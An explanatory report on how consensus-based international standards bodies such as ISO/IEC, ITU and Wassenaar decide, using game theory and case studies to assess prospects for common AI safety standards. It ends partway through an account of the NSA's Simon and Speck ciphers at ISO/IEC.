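# Consensus-based international bodies and common technical standards for AI safety

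## What is a consensus-based standards body?

In the President of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), 22 leaders and ministers asked UN member states to explore creating an international institution that could set standards for frontier models (the most capable AI models of their time), enable verification, and convene states when a model crosses a threshold of dangerous ability. Whether such an institution could work depends a good deal on how existing standards bodies operate, because many of them decide by consensus and few can punish a member that ignores the result.

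A consensus-based standards body is an organisation whose members negotiate a common technical text and publish it once they have reached general agreement. The members are governments in some bodies and national standards institutes in others, and companies usually supply many of the technical experts. The standards cover subjects such as freight containers, paper sizes, telephone networks, food additives and airport runways.

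### Standards and the law

A technical standard is a published document that sets requirements, test methods or definitions for repeated use. The definition used by HZN, the Croatian standards institute, also requires that the document be based on consensus and approved by a recognised body. A company's internal safety policy meets neither requirement, however detailed it is. Standards also differ from regulations, although HZN's *Concepts, terms, definitions* groups both under "normative documents". A standard is voluntary unless a law or a contract makes it binding.

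Writing a standard, adopting it, making it law and checking compliance are separate acts, usually performed by different people, though public discussion often conflates them. Experts from companies, universities and public agencies write the draft. The members of the standards body adopt it by consensus or by vote. Legislators or regulators can then give it legal force. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) explains that voluntary standards become binding if policymakers refer to them in regulation. Laboratories, auditors or inspectors check whether a product or an organisation meets the standard, a process called conformity assessment.

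CEN and CENELEC, the two European organisations that lead the work on standards for the European Union's AI Act, write and adopt the texts but cannot give them legal effect. The European Commission can do that by publishing a reference to a text in the EU's Official Journal, which makes the text a harmonised standard. A company that follows a harmonised standard is legally presumed to comply with the part of the law the standard covers.

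"Adoption" can also mean republishing an international standard as a national one. Members of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and its sister organisation, the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), have the right to do this, but voting for a standard does not oblige a country to use it at home.

Voluntary standards can still matter a great deal to governments. ISO/IEC (2026) point out in the *ISO/IEC Directives, Part 1*, the rulebook for their technical work, that the World Trade Organization's agreement on technical barriers to trade gives international standards a special status. Under the agreement, governments should usually base their technical regulations on relevant international standards where these exist. A country whose preferred method becomes the international standard therefore gains an advantage under trade law, while a country whose method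 is rejected may later have to defend its own rules. The WTO committee in charge of the agreement has set out six principles for deciding whether a standard counts as international, including consensus.

### What consensus means

The most widely used definition of consensus comes from ISO/IEC Guide 2, a vocabulary of standardisation, and ISO/IEC repeat it in the 2026 Directives. Consensus is general agreement without "sustained opposition" on any substantial issue from an important section of the "concerned interests", those with a stake in the subject. Members must also have tried to take every party's views into account and to reconcile conflicting arguments. A note to the definition adds that consensus need not imply unanimity.

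If one delegation in a committee of twenty countries objects to a draft, the draft cannot pass under a unanimity rule. Under a simple majority rule, it would pass even if nine of the twenty opposed it. Under the Guide 2 definition, somebody has to judge whether the objection concerns a substantial issue, whether the delegation keeps it up, and whether the people behind it form an important part of those with a stake in the subject.

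In ISO and IEC, the committee's leadership, and above all its chair, judges whether consensus exists. An objection counts as sustained opposition only if it is voiced at a minuted meeting, maintained by an important part of the concerned interest, and incompatible with the committee's consensus. If an objection fails any of these tests, the leadership records it and continues the work. If it meets them all, the leadership must try in good faith to resolve it, but the work may continue if the attempt fails. The Directives describe sustained opposition as "not akin to a right to veto", though the objectors can appeal. When the chair doubts whether consensus exists on a revised draft, a two-thirds majority of the participating members who vote can settle the matter.

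This arrangement gives the chair wide discretion, because the Directives leave the leadership to decide case by case what "concerned interests" means. Engineers arguing over a test method can probably accept that. Governments are less likely to accept a chair's finding that their objection comes from an unimportant party. In many intergovernmental bodies, consensus means in practice that no member formally objects. That is much closer to unanimity, and it gives a holdout (a member that withholds agreement to stop a decision or to extract a concession) far more power than it would have in an ISO committee. *International AI Institutions*, a literature review of proposals for new AI bodies, lists the choice between consensus and simple majority as an open design question.

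### Who the members are

States created the International Telecommunication Union (ITU) and the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) by treaty, and both are specialised agencies of the United Nations. eTrade for all's *New global agreements on AI, metaverse and sustainability* reports that ITU has 194 Member States and more than 1,000 member companies, universities and other organisations. For ITU's standardisation arm, ITU-T, the *Proceedings of the World Telecommunication Standardization Assembly* (2025) defines a "Question" as an area of work for study and a "Recommendation" as the text that answers it, usually produced by an expert study group. An assembly that meets every four years decides which study groups exist and what they study. ICAO places its standards in annexes to the Chicago Convention of 1944, which gives them a firmer legal footing than ITU Recommendations have.

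Regional bodies limit their membership to one part of the world, but they differ in who represents each country. The Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) is a political organisation of governments, represented by diplomats and ministers, that also agrees common rules and guides for its region. The voting members of CEN and CENELEC are the national standards institutes and electrotechnical committees of European countries. Some of these institutes are private.

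ISO and IEC are worldwide federations of national institutes. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* describes both as private organisations in which national delegations have equal votes. They run a joint subcommittee on artificial intelligence, SC 42. In joint committees each country has one vote, even if it has separate members in ISO and IEC, so a small country's vote counts as much as that of the United States or China. Companies cannot vote, but their staff can take part as experts nominated by a national body or through outside organisations in liaison with a committee. These organisations may comment on drafts and, in some cases, propose new work.

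Each form of membership has drawbacks. The policy brief *The Role of AI Safety Institutes* rates ISO and IEC as more promising for AI than ITU, whose work is more political because it is part of the UN system. The brief repeats a criticism that weak procedures at ITU let through poor or politically motivated proposals and that some large US companies left as a result. The evidence for this criticism is thin, since the brief relies on a 2023 commentary. The brief also criticizes ISO and IEC for responding to members' proposals rather than setting their own agenda, working slowly, and charging for access to most of their standards.

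### From proposal to publication

Suppose Canada's national body wants an international standard for testing how well AI models resist misuse. It fills in a proposal form with a justification, nominates a project leader and supplies a first draft or at least an outline. The members of the relevant committee then vote by correspondence, normally over 12 weeks. Only participating members (P-members), who have undertaken to work actively in the committee, can vote at this stage; observing members follow the papers. The project goes ahead if two-thirds of the P-members who vote approve it and at least five of them promise to provide experts, or four if the committee has fewer than 17 P-members. A vote against the proposal counts only if the member states a reason.

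A working group of experts then prepares a working draft. Once the group agrees on it, the committee secretariat circulates it as a committee draft, and national bodies have eight to 16 weeks to comment. This is the main stage for finding consensus. The committee must respond to every comment, and further drafts follow until the chair judges that the P-members have reached consensus, or until the committee abandons or defers the project. The chair may skip this stage if the experts already agree, unless skipping it would put consensus or quality at risk.

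The enquiry draft then goes to all national bodies, including those outside the committee, for a 12-week vote. It passes if it meets two tests:

- at least two-thirds of the votes from P-members are in favour;
- no more than one-quarter of all votes are against.

The count excludes abstentions and negative votes without technical comments. A member cannot make a yes vote conditional on changes to the text.

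The second test is often harder to pass. If 24 P-members vote 17 to 7, the draft has 71% of their votes and clears the two-thirds mark. But 29% are against, which is over the one-quarter limit, so the draft fails if nobody else votes. If six other national bodies also vote yes, the share against falls to 7 of 30, or 23%, and the draft passes. One opponent cannot block a draft, but a bloc with more than a quarter of the votes can. A government that dislikes a draft for strategic reasons must also give a technical objection for its vote to count, but a competent delegation can usually find one.

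If the draft passes and the committee makes no technical changes, it goes straight to publication. If the committee makes technical changes, the usual next step is a final draft. National bodies vote on it for six weeks under the same two tests, and after that no one may alter the technical content. If the final draft passes, it is published within six weeks. If it fails, it goes back to the committee, which can revise it, cancel the project or publish the text as a Technical Specification, a document of lower standing that ISO and IEC use when there is not yet enough agreement for a full standard.

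The default voting and comment periods alone add up to 38 weeks if every stage takes place once, excluding drafting time. The Directives set a maximum for the whole process but give no average. ISO (2026) told its committees in a May circular that, under the new edition in force since 5 October 2026, every project must reach the approval stage within 36 months, with a single extension of up to 12 months for an international standard. The central office cancels projects that miss the limit. The limit excludes comparative testing between laboratories and preliminary work, which may take up to 24 months before a formal proposal. A standard can therefore take four years or more from first idea to publication under these rules.

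Standards also become outdated after publication. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes* gave five years as the typical interval between revisions and called the slowness of the process a particular problem for AI. From May 2027, ISO will replace its systematic review with "stability dates", for which each committee will be responsible. Committees could already revise a standard sooner, so the change may make little difference to one that cannot agree on what to revise.

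### Formal decision rules

ITU-T has two ways of approving a Recommendation. The traditional procedure, for texts with regulatory or policy implications, leaves the decision to Member States. Under the alternative procedure, ITU announces a four-week "last call" in which Member States and Sector Members (companies and organisations that belong to ITU-T) may comment. The January 2024 edition of the procedure did not change the process (ITU, 2024).

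The comparison also includes the Codex Alimentarius Commission, which the UN's food and health agencies created to set food standards, and the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which sets standards against money laundering and the financing of terrorism. The table follows the 2026 Directives for ISO and IEC. For the other bodies, it gives the basic rule and leaves out exceptions and detailed thresholds.

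| Body | Who decides | Basic rule for adopting a text | If members remain divided |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC | National bodies, one vote per country | Two-thirds of P-members' votes in favour, and no more than one-quarter of all votes against | The committee revises the draft, publishes a lesser document or cancels the project |
| ITU-T | Member States; Sector Members also comment under the alternative procedure | Traditional procedure: no opposition from Member States at the study group meeting. Alternative procedure: approval after a last call without substantive comments | The study group works on the comments and reconsiders the text |
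| Codex Alimentarius | Member governments | Consensus, after every effort to reach it | A majority of the votes cast decides |
| ICAO | The Council, a group of states that the full membership elects | Two-thirds of the Council | A majority of all member states can still disapprove the text before it takes effect |
| CEN-CENELEC | National members | A vote that gives larger countries more weight | The draft passes or fails on the weighted count |
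| ASEAN | Member governments | Consultation and consensus | The leaders' summit may decide how to reach the decision |
| FATF | Delegations of the members, meeting in plenary | Consensus | The proposal waits until the objectors give way or the text changes |

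## When can governments with opposed interests agree on a standard?

A decision rule sets how many members must accept a text, but whether they accept it and later follow it depends on what each stands to gain or lose. Two governments that only need to match each other can agree quickly and need no inspectors. If they favor rival test methods, they may bargain for years, although the one that gives way will usually keep to the result. Compliance becomes the main problem when each government would gain by signing a standard and then quietly ignoring it. Political scientists use simple games to tell these situations apart.

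### Three games

In the tables below, country A chooses a row and country B chooses a column. Each cell gives A's payoff first and B's second. The sizes of the numbers are illustrative.

Pure coordination is the easiest case. Suppose two countries want to exchange reports of AI incidents and need a common file format. If the available formats work equally well for both countries, the only bad outcome is that they choose different ones.

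| | B uses format 1 | B uses format 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A uses format 1 | 2, 2 | 0, 0 |
| A uses format 2 | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |

If both countries expect format 1, both will use it, because a country that switched alone would cut its payoff from 2 to 0. A published standard gives everyone the same expectation, and nobody has to punish deviations.

In a distributional conflict, all members want a common standard, but each gains most from a different one. Suppose two countries have built their laboratories around different methods of testing AI models. A common method would let them accept each other's results, but the country that gives up its method must retrain staff and replace equipment.

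| | B uses A's method | B uses B's method |
|---|---|---|
| A uses A's method | 3, 1 | 0, 0 |
| A uses B's method | 0, 0 | 1, 3 |

Game theorists call this game Battle of the Sexes. Either common method is stable once both countries use it. If they settle on A's method, B gets 1 by using it and 0 by going back to its own. The difficulty is in choosing a method, because each country can hold out in the hope that the other will give way.

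Krasner (1991), in *Global Communications and National Power*, argued that conflicts of this kind had shaped the international rules on broadcasting, radio frequencies, telecommunications and remote sensing (observation of the earth from satellites). Other research on international cooperation had concentrated on market failure, in which countries miss a benefit they could all share, and better knowledge or institutions would help them reach it. According to Krasner, governments in global communications were instead disputing which of several efficient outcomes to choose. An outcome is efficient if no country can do better without another doing worse, and economists call the set of these outcomes the Pareto frontier. Both matching cells in the table lie on it, so better information would not help A and B choose between them. Krasner attributed the results to the countries' interests and relative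 power.

In a Prisoners' Dilemma, every country wants the others to follow the standard but has an incentive to break it. Suppose countries A and B agree to hold back any AI model that fails a common safety test. Both are safer if both keep the agreement, but each gains commercially by releasing a failed model while the other complies.

| | B keeps the agreement | B cheats |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps the agreement | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
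| A cheats | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

In the Prisoners' Dilemma, A does better by cheating whatever B does. A gets 4 instead of 3 if B keeps the agreement, and 1 instead of 0 if B cheats. B faces the same choice, so both cheat and get 1 each, although both would have preferred 3. This is the only one of these games that needs enforcement, because in the others a country doesn't gain by breaking an agreement that the other keeps.

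Countries can enforce an agreement without a court if each can respond to the other's cheating. Suppose they play the game every year, and each stops cooperating for good once it sees the other cheat. A country that cheats gains 1 point in the first year and loses 2 in every later year, so it is better off keeping the agreement if it values next year's payoff at least a third as much as this year's. If cheating goes unnoticed for two years, that threshold rises to about 58%, so monitoring helps sustain the agreement even where nobody can impose a fine.

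Abbott and Snidal (2001), in *International "Standards" and International Governance*, made the same distinction between types of standard. Some standards become more useful to each country as more countries adopt them, which makes agreeing on them a coordination problem. Others limit harm that one party does to others, such as pollution, and these have the structure of a Prisoners' Dilemma. Abbott and Snidal also separated physical or technological effects from the effects of public policy. Choosing a size for freight containers, for example, is a technological coordination problem, while a government that loosens its banking rules to attract business creates a Prisoners' Dilemma over policy with its neighbours. Abbott and Snidal concluded that these different problems lead to different governance arrangements, so a method that works for container sizes may not work for bank regulation.

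### Bargaining before enforcement

Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, criticised Krasner and others for treating coordination and the Prisoners' Dilemma as alternatives, when most real agreements involve both. Governments can write almost any treaty in many ways and will disagree about which version is best, so they must first bargain over the terms and then enforce the version they choose. Fearon allowed that a very few agreements, such as guidelines for air traffic control, may largely enforce themselves. An AI safety test would probably raise both problems. Countries would argue over whose method to use, and a developer's home government might later be tempted to overlook a failed test.

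Fearon modelled the bargaining as a war of attrition, in which two states hold out for different deals until one gives way. Both go without the benefits of an agreement while they wait. They then play a repeated Prisoners' Dilemma under the winner's deal. Both bargaining and enforcement depend on the "shadow of the future", meaning how much states care about later payoffs. Earlier theorists had regarded a long shadow as good for cooperation, since a state that cares about later payoffs will not risk them by cheating. Fearon showed that a long shadow also makes states bargain harder, because the winner will enjoy the better deal for longer.

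A numerical example shows the size of both effects. Two states must choose between a deal that gives A 0.7 units of benefit a year and B 0.3, and a deal that reverses the shares. Having no deal costs each state 0.2 a year. In Fearon's model, if neither state concedes at once,

expected delay = D ÷ [r × (1 + c₁ + c₂ − D)]

where D is the gap between the better and the worse deal, r is the annual rate at which the states discount future benefits, and c₁ and c₂ are their yearly costs of having no deal. D is 0.4 here. With a discount rate of 10%, the expected delay is four years. If the states care more about the future and the rate is 5%, it is eight years.

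Enforcement becomes easier by the same factor. If a state can gain 1.5 units a year by cheating until the other side notices, and cooperation then ends for good, the state with the 0.3 share will keep the deal at a discount rate of 10% as long as cheating would be detected within about three and a half years. At 5%, it will keep the deal even if detection takes almost seven years. Because a permanent institution lets its members expect to deal with each other for longer, it may make a standard easier to enforce but harder to agree on.

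Fearon's model allows only two possible deals, whereas real negotiators can often settle on something in between. An even split would also be easier to enforce between equally powerful states, because a state with a smaller share is more tempted to cheat. But states are often unequal. Fearon treats a state as more powerful if it loses less from having no agreement, and a weaker state will accept a smaller share because having no agreement would be even worse for it.

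### Strictness and coverage

Governments also disagree about how strict a standard should be. Suppose five members rate strictness from 0 to 10, and their upper limits are 2, 3, 5, 7 and 9. Each prefers any standard within its limit to no standard. If they adopt the strictest text that can pass, its strictness will be 2 under unanimity, 3 if at least four members must agree, and 5 under a simple majority.

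On those figures, majority voting is the better choice for anyone who wants a strict standard, but outvoted members of a voluntary body can leave. Suppose they do, and that the most reluctant member has half of the computing power behind the world's frontier models, while the other four have an eighth each.

| Decision rule | Strictest text that passes | Members that leave | Frontier computing covered |
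|---|---|---|---|
| Unanimity | 2 | None | 100% |
| Four of five | 3 | The member with limit 2 | 50% |
| Simple majority | 5 | The members with limits 2 and 3 | 37.5% |

The equal division among the other four makes little difference. Level 5 covers less than half of the activity as long as the member with limit 3 has any frontier computing.

The type of risk determines whether the lost coverage matters more than the added strictness. If the safety benefit rose in proportion to both strictness and coverage, level 5 would need to cover more than 40% of the computing to beat level 2 with full coverage, and at 37.5% it falls just short. Coverage would matter more if one badly tested model anywhere could do most of the damage, and less if accidents mainly harmed the developer's own country. Developers might also move their computing to a former member, which would reduce coverage further.

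The limits can change. A reluctant member might accept a higher level in return for money, technology or access to a market. A member that leaves may keep some rules of its own. Adding members can weaken an agreement. For example, a sixth member with a limit of 1 would lower the unanimous standard to 1. *A Deepening/Widening Tradeoff?*, a conference paper on world trade rules, examines whether an international regime becomes less able to promote cooperation as it gains members.

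ISO's looser definition of consensus would not remove the difficulty. A committee chair can overrule a small objector, but could hardly call a member with half of the computing power an unimportant part of the concerned interests.

### The case for consensus, and hidden power

The main practical argument for consensus is that members that could have blocked a text have less reason to leave the body or ignore the text. This argument is strongest where nobody can punish a defector. Farrell and Simcoe (2009), in *Choosing the Rules for Consensus Standardization*, cite a theoretical result by Maggi and Morelli that unanimity may be the best voting rule when members' decisions have to be self-enforcing. The result concerns a yes-or-no vote on changing the status quo in which members know each other's preferences, so it is less helpful when they must choose between rival methods.

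Consensus can also make a standard more legitimate at home. A minister whose delegation could have blocked a standard cannot easily claim that foreigners imposed it. Because the majority cannot outvote an objector, it also has a reason to find out what the objection is. A small country's laboratory may know, for example, that a test works badly in the local language, which larger delegations might never have tried. But objectors can also exaggerate. Fearon points out that negotiators can bluff because they usually know better than anyone else the least they would accept.

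Members' equality under a consensus rule may be largely formal. Steinberg's *In the Shadow of Law or Power?* (2002) examines the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the 1947 trade treaty, and its successor, the World Trade Organization. When governments bargained within the rules, consensus produced roughly balanced results that left no country worse off. When they brought in power from outside the rules, such as the size of their markets, that power was "invisibly weighting" the process, and the results were lopsided and could leave some countries worse off.

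Steinberg found that governments launched rounds of trade talks through rule-based bargaining but used power at the close, when the talks produced binding law. At the end of the Uruguay Round, for instance, the United States and the European Community joined the new WTO and withdrew from the old treaty. A country that rejected the package would have lost its guaranteed access to their markets. Governments still had a formal right to object, but most could not risk losing that access.

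The member with half the computing in the five-member example has the same kind of power. Its threat to leave holds the others near level 2, and switching from unanimity to majority voting would not remove that threat. A small member with the same low limit would have strong bargaining power under unanimity but almost none under majority voting.

### Delay and quality

Delay is the best-documented drawback of consensus, though some delay may be useful. Farrell and Simcoe analysed a war of attrition between the sponsors of two proposals. Each sponsor knows the quality of its own proposal but not that of the other. Both benefit from a better standard, but the sponsor whose proposal wins benefits more. They cannot merge the proposals or pay each other to give way, so each can only hold out or concede.

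A sponsor with a good proposal gains more by winning, but its gain from conceding depends on the rival's proposal, so it has more reason to hold out. The sponsor with the weaker proposal therefore concedes first, and the committee adopts the better standard even if no neutral expert could have told which proposal was better.

The value lost to delay in this sorting depends on vested interest, which Farrell and Simcoe measure as the winner's extra gain divided by the loser's gain. If quality is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, tossing a coin at the start would give an average quality of 0.5 without delay. By their formula, the war of attrition has a value of 0.53, after subtracting the loss from waiting, if the winner gains twice as much as the loser. If the winner gains three times as much, the value falls to 0.46, and the committee would do better to toss the coin.

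Delay wastes the most value when both proposals are good. If the winner gains twice as much as the loser, a losing sponsor with a proposal of quality 0.9 holds out until delay has destroyed 81% of the agreement's value. In return, the committee gets only a choice between two proposals of almost equal merit.

Farrell and Simcoe suggest giving a neutral participant a tie-breaking vote. Even a participant who knows nothing about the proposals can improve on both an immediate coin toss and letting the sides hold out indefinitely, by waiting for a while and then choosing at random. Rules that reduce vested interest, such as requirements to license patents on reasonable terms, also shorten the delay.

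All this assumes that sponsors differ only in the quality of their proposals. Farrell and Simcoe acknowledge that large firms may be less eager for a standard than small ones and so find it easier to wait. Governments differ in the same way. A state that loses little from having no standard can outlast the others even when its proposal is worse, so delay in an intergovernmental body may favor powerful states as much as good proposals.

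### Commercial stakes at the Internet Engineering Task Force

*Standard Setting Committees* (Simcoe, 2012) tested whether conflicting interests slow agreement in practice. It studied the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the standards the internet runs on. IETF working groups decide by "rough consensus", and each group's chair judges whether the group has reached it. Most early participants were academic and government researchers. The private sector's share rose from about 50% in 1993 to over 80% by 2001, and companies brought their rivalries with them. For example, Microsoft and AOL submitted competing instant messaging proposals to one working group while they were fighting over that market.

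For the 2010 manuscript of the study, Simcoe collected 2,601 drafts that participants submitted to 249 working groups between 1993 and 2003. He measured commercial interest by the share of domains on a group's mailing list that ended in .com or .net, which he called the "suit-to-beard" ratio. Simply comparing more and less commercial groups would have been misleading, because commercially important technologies may also be more complex.

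He controlled for this by comparing standards with a second kind of IETF document. The IETF publishes some texts for information or experiment without endorsing them. These go through the same publication process as standards, often in the same working group, but companies have little reason to fight over them, since nobody is expected to follow them. If commercial participation delays standards more than it delays these documents, rivalry over the standard is the likely cause.

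The main comparison covered 773 standards, with 393 unendorsed documents as controls. Each additional percentage point of private-sector participation was associated with 7.8 more days of delay for standards than for the controls. Participation grew by about 30 points over the period, which implies almost eight extra months. That is a substantial effect, given that the average standard took 774 days, or a little over two years.

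The size of the effect is less certain. The estimate fell to 5.4 days when Simcoe compared documents only within the same working group, and rose to 12.3 days when he allowed for the possibility that authors had moved contested drafts off the standards track. The effect was strongest for the standards closest to users' applications, where companies were innovating fastest, and weaker for the basic protocols that the IETF had settled before the commercial boom.

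Standards with an academic or non-profit author took about five months longer than the controls, but the difference was not statistically significant within working groups. Simcoe suggests that these authors had less to offer in a compromise. A large company can give way on one standard in return for support on another, while a university researcher usually works on only one or two. In his theoretical model, delay becomes excessive only when members have conflicting interests and also find it hard to make concessions. Governments that negotiate over several subjects at once may therefore have an advantage over a specialised committee.

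The study does not show whether the delay did any harm, because Simcoe did not measure its effect on users and the standards that took longer may have been better. He also chose standards that companies follow willingly because incompatible products are less useful. This let him study bargaining without having to separate it from cheating, but it makes the IETF a poor guide to how governments would behave after agreeing to a burdensome safety rule.

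### Good compliance with undemanding rules

By the mid-1990s, several scholars had argued that governments generally comply with international regulatory agreements despite little enforcement, and that the remaining breaches call for better management rather than punishment. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, largely accepted the facts but rejected the policy conclusion. Governments choose what goes into a treaty, and if they agree only to what they would have done anyway, they will comply almost perfectly without enforcement. That compliance is weak evidence that they would comply with a demanding rule.

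Unanimity in the five-member example could easily produce such a record. If all five members already required at least level 2 at home, they would all comply with a common standard at level 2 without changing anything they do. If the standard were set at level 5, some members would have to change their conduct and might gain by cheating. Compliance would probably fall, even if average safety improved.

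Fearon found a related selection effect in his model. Governments that expect any deal to collapse have no reason to negotiate seriously. Researchers therefore mostly observe negotiations on subjects where monitoring and enforcement are feasible, which makes enforcement look less important than it is.

The management school's reply is that threats do little about the causes of most breaches. Its best-known members, the legal scholars Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes, attributed most breaches to ambiguous texts, a lack of administrative capacity and the time governments need to adapt. A country without a competent testing laboratory will fail a demanding standard however severe the penalty. An undemanding agreement can also be a first step, because members that meet regularly and exchange information may later be willing to tighten it.

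Downs and colleagues have the stronger argument about evidence, because a high compliance rate cannot show whether a rule is effective or empty. But a rule with high compliance may still be effective. Raustiala (2000), in *Compliance & Effectiveness in International Regulatory Cooperation*, distinguishes compliance, which means that conduct matches a rule, from effectiveness, which means that the rule has changed conduct. To judge effectiveness, researchers must estimate what governments would have done without the agreement. For an AI safety standard, they would need to record how developers test and release models before it takes effect, and preferably compare countries that adopt it with countries that do not.

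The remedy depends on why a government breaks the rule. Training and money can help a government that lacks laboratories or inspectors, but they will not remove the incentive in a Prisoners' Dilemma, where a government that is able to comply still gains by cheating.

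## What happens when some members refuse to agree?

Since 2014, holdouts have stopped, delayed or weakened proposals in at least four international forums that deal with advanced technology: an export control arrangement, an ISO/IEC committee on cryptography and two sets of UN-backed talks. The holdouts were either a single government or a minority of seven or eight. The other members' options depended mainly on whether they needed the holdouts' cooperation.

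### Russia and the Wassenaar Arrangement

The Wassenaar Arrangement, founded in 1996, coordinates export controls on conventional arms and dual-use goods, meaning civilian products that also have military uses. Its 42 participating states include Russia, Ukraine, the United States and most members of the EU. China applied to join in the 2000s, but according to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), its application stalled because members worried about the country's record on proliferation.

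The Arrangement maintains one control list for munitions and another for dual-use goods. Members propose changes, and those that reach consensus go to a plenary meeting each December for approval. Each government then writes the changes into its own export rules. After the December 2011 plenary, for example, the United States revised 28 entries on its national list, according to the Federal Register's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2011 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2012). SIPRI points out that the lists bind members politically but not legally. Even so, many non-members copy them, and the EU bases its own export law on them.

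Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 put two members of the Arrangement at war. Since then, Russia has vetoed new entries, and several major proposals have failed. Russia probably had little to lose from its vetoes. Many other members had already sanctioned it, so a tighter common list would mostly have restricted its own access to technology.

Members still agreed on some changes despite the vetoes. The Wassenaar Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes* (2025) lists updated entries on lasers, cameras, seabed surveying equipment and parachutes, and the removal of some temperature sensors and underwater lights that no longer had military significance. Many of the agreed changes loosened controls. National Law Review's *EU export control list update* (2026) reports that the changes that came through the export control regimes include raising the power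 threshold for one class of industrial laser from 1 to 2 kilowatts and the threshold for battery cells from 350 to 500 watt-hours per kilogram.

The Australia Group, which covers chemical and biological items, is a rough comparison because it also decides by consensus but does not include Russia. In the same round of updates, it tightened its control on machines that build DNA and RNA. The control now covers machines that can make chains longer than 500 bases, down from 1,500. Biological equipment may be less contentious than computer chips, but the comparison suggests that the trouble at Wassenaar came from combining a consensus rule with one hostile member rather than from consensus alone.

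Other members responded by adopting the blocked controls themselves. In September 2024, the US Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Control List Additions and Revisions* (2024) imposed controls on quantum computers and their components, tools for making advanced chips, the technology behind a new type of transistor used in high-performance chips, and 3D printers for metal parts. It described these controls as consistent with those of international partners. Gibson Dunn's *US Deploys New Playbook for Plurilateral Export Controls* (2024) attributes the new approach to the failure to reach consensus at Wassenaar.

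The US rule, in which Russia had no say, also gave other governments a reason to join. Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Issues New Advanced Tech Controls Including for Quantum, Chips* (2024) reports that exporters can ship the newly controlled items without a licence to countries that have "equivalent national controls" on them. Governments that copy the control therefore get easier trade with the United States, without the wait for American licences. The first countries to qualify were close allies in Western Europe, plus Australia and Japan, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Qualms About Quantum*.

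The EU needed longer because, under its law, the European Commission may amend the EU list only to reflect commitments that the member states have accepted under the export control regimes or through treaties. A Russian veto at Wassenaar could therefore keep an item off the EU list even if every EU government wanted it there. To get around this, the Commission proposed in January 2024 that the member states confirm the commitments among themselves, after which it would add the items. The member states did so in May 2025, more than three years after the invasion.

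That year's update created a separate series of EU-only entries, which included quantum computers and very powerful chips. The member states accepted more commitments in April 2026, and the resulting list took effect on 20 November. It extends the chip controls to data-centre chips with as little as roughly a quarter of the earlier threshold performance, if they pack enough computing power into each square millimetre. It also covers more equipment for extreme ultraviolet lithography, the method used to print the finest circuit patterns. EU sanctions ban exports to Russia of everything on the list, including the new entries, with some exceptions.

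More governments have since done the same, according to SIPRI's *Dual-use and arms trade controls*. South Korea added advanced computing chips and chip-making equipment to its list in September 2026. Yulchon's *Korea's Revised Export Control Of Strategic Items* (2026) describes these additions as updates the regimes had adopted, which is hard to reconcile with the European account of an impasse.

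Nobody has replaced the Arrangement itself. WorldECR (2024) reported that the United States and its allies were considering a "Wassenaar minus one" without Russia, but SIPRI found in June 2026 that such proposals had gained little traction. One reason may be that Wassenaar is still useful to the members working around it. They had discussed controls on quantum computers, chips and 3D printing there before adopting them nationally, so they had earlier discussions to build on. That benefit could fade, since in March 2025 the US Commerce Department reportedly restricted staff travel to Wassenaar meetings. The Arrangement scheduled its thirtieth-anniversary plenary for December 2026 with the same membership and consensus rule.

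### The NSA's ciphers at ISO/IEC

Refusing to agree can be useful, though Russia's vetoes make it look like plain obstruction. In SC 27, the ISO/IEC subcommittee on information security, a minority of national delegations stopped a proposal from the US National Security Agency (NSA) that the agency would not fully explain.

The delegations had reason to be suspicious. The NSA had earlier designed Dual_EC_DRBG, a method of generating the random numbers from which computers make encryption keys. ISO standardised it in November 2005, before the US standards institute NIST did. The method relied on two fixed points on a mathematical curve. Anyone who knew a secret number linking them could use a short stretch of output to work out the generator's internal state and predict the numbers that followed. Documents leaked by Edward Snowden in 2013 strengthened earlier suspicions that the NSA had planted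 this weakness. Ashur and Luykx describe the generator as "backdoored" in *An Account of the ISO/IEC Standardization of Simon and Speck*.

The NSA published Simon and Speck in the same year. Both are families of block ciphers, which encrypt data in fixed-size pieces, and both suit devices with little computing power. In 2014, the US national body proposed adding them to ISO/IEC 29192-2, a standard that already contained two such ciphers. The NSA said this would help the US Department of Defense buy secure equipment on the commercial market. It also attested that it knew of no technique that would let anyone exploit either cipher.

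The agency had not published a design rationale, the document in which designers explain their choices and the attacks they have tried. ESMT's *The NSA still gets their way when it comes to cryptographic standards* calls such a document mandatory best practice for a new cipher. Without one, outside analysts have to guess why the designers chose, for example, a particular number of rounds (the repeated steps that scramble the data).

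In early 2015, only four national bodies responded to the first call for views on the ciphers Simon and Speck. The United States and Russia were in favour, and Germany and Norway were against. Two of the ciphers' NSA designers became co-editors of the project, so they handled the objections to their own work. At a meeting in India that October, about half of the experts who commented said they did not yet understand the ciphers' security well enough. When the same concern was raised again the following spring, the editors replied that the committee had already decided to include the ciphers.

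National bodies then voted on three successive committee drafts.

| Meeting that considered the result | In favour | Against | Share in favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2017, Hamilton | 15 | 8 | 65% |
| October 2017, Berlin | 15 | 7 | 68% |
| April 2018, Wuhan | 14 | 8 | 64% |

In the first ballot, another 26 national bodies abstained, and many national bodies lack the expertise to judge a cipher. Because abstentions do not count, votes against the draft from eight of the 49 bodies were enough to keep support just below two-thirds. As concessions, the editors then promised a design rationale and dropped every version with blocks smaller than 128 bits, after critics had warned that small blocks were open to general attacks.

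The designers' rationale appeared in 2017 and made matters worse. They claimed a security margin of about 30% on average and more than 25% in every case. The security margin is the share of a cipher's rounds that the best attack does not reach, so if the best attack reaches 30 of 40 rounds, the margin is 25%. When committee experts recalculated the margins from the designers' own statements, no version of Speck exceeded 18.2%, and one version of Simon had only 12.5%. The designers replied that the experts had mistaken a cautious upper bound for an exact figure, and they halved one of the estimates for Simon.

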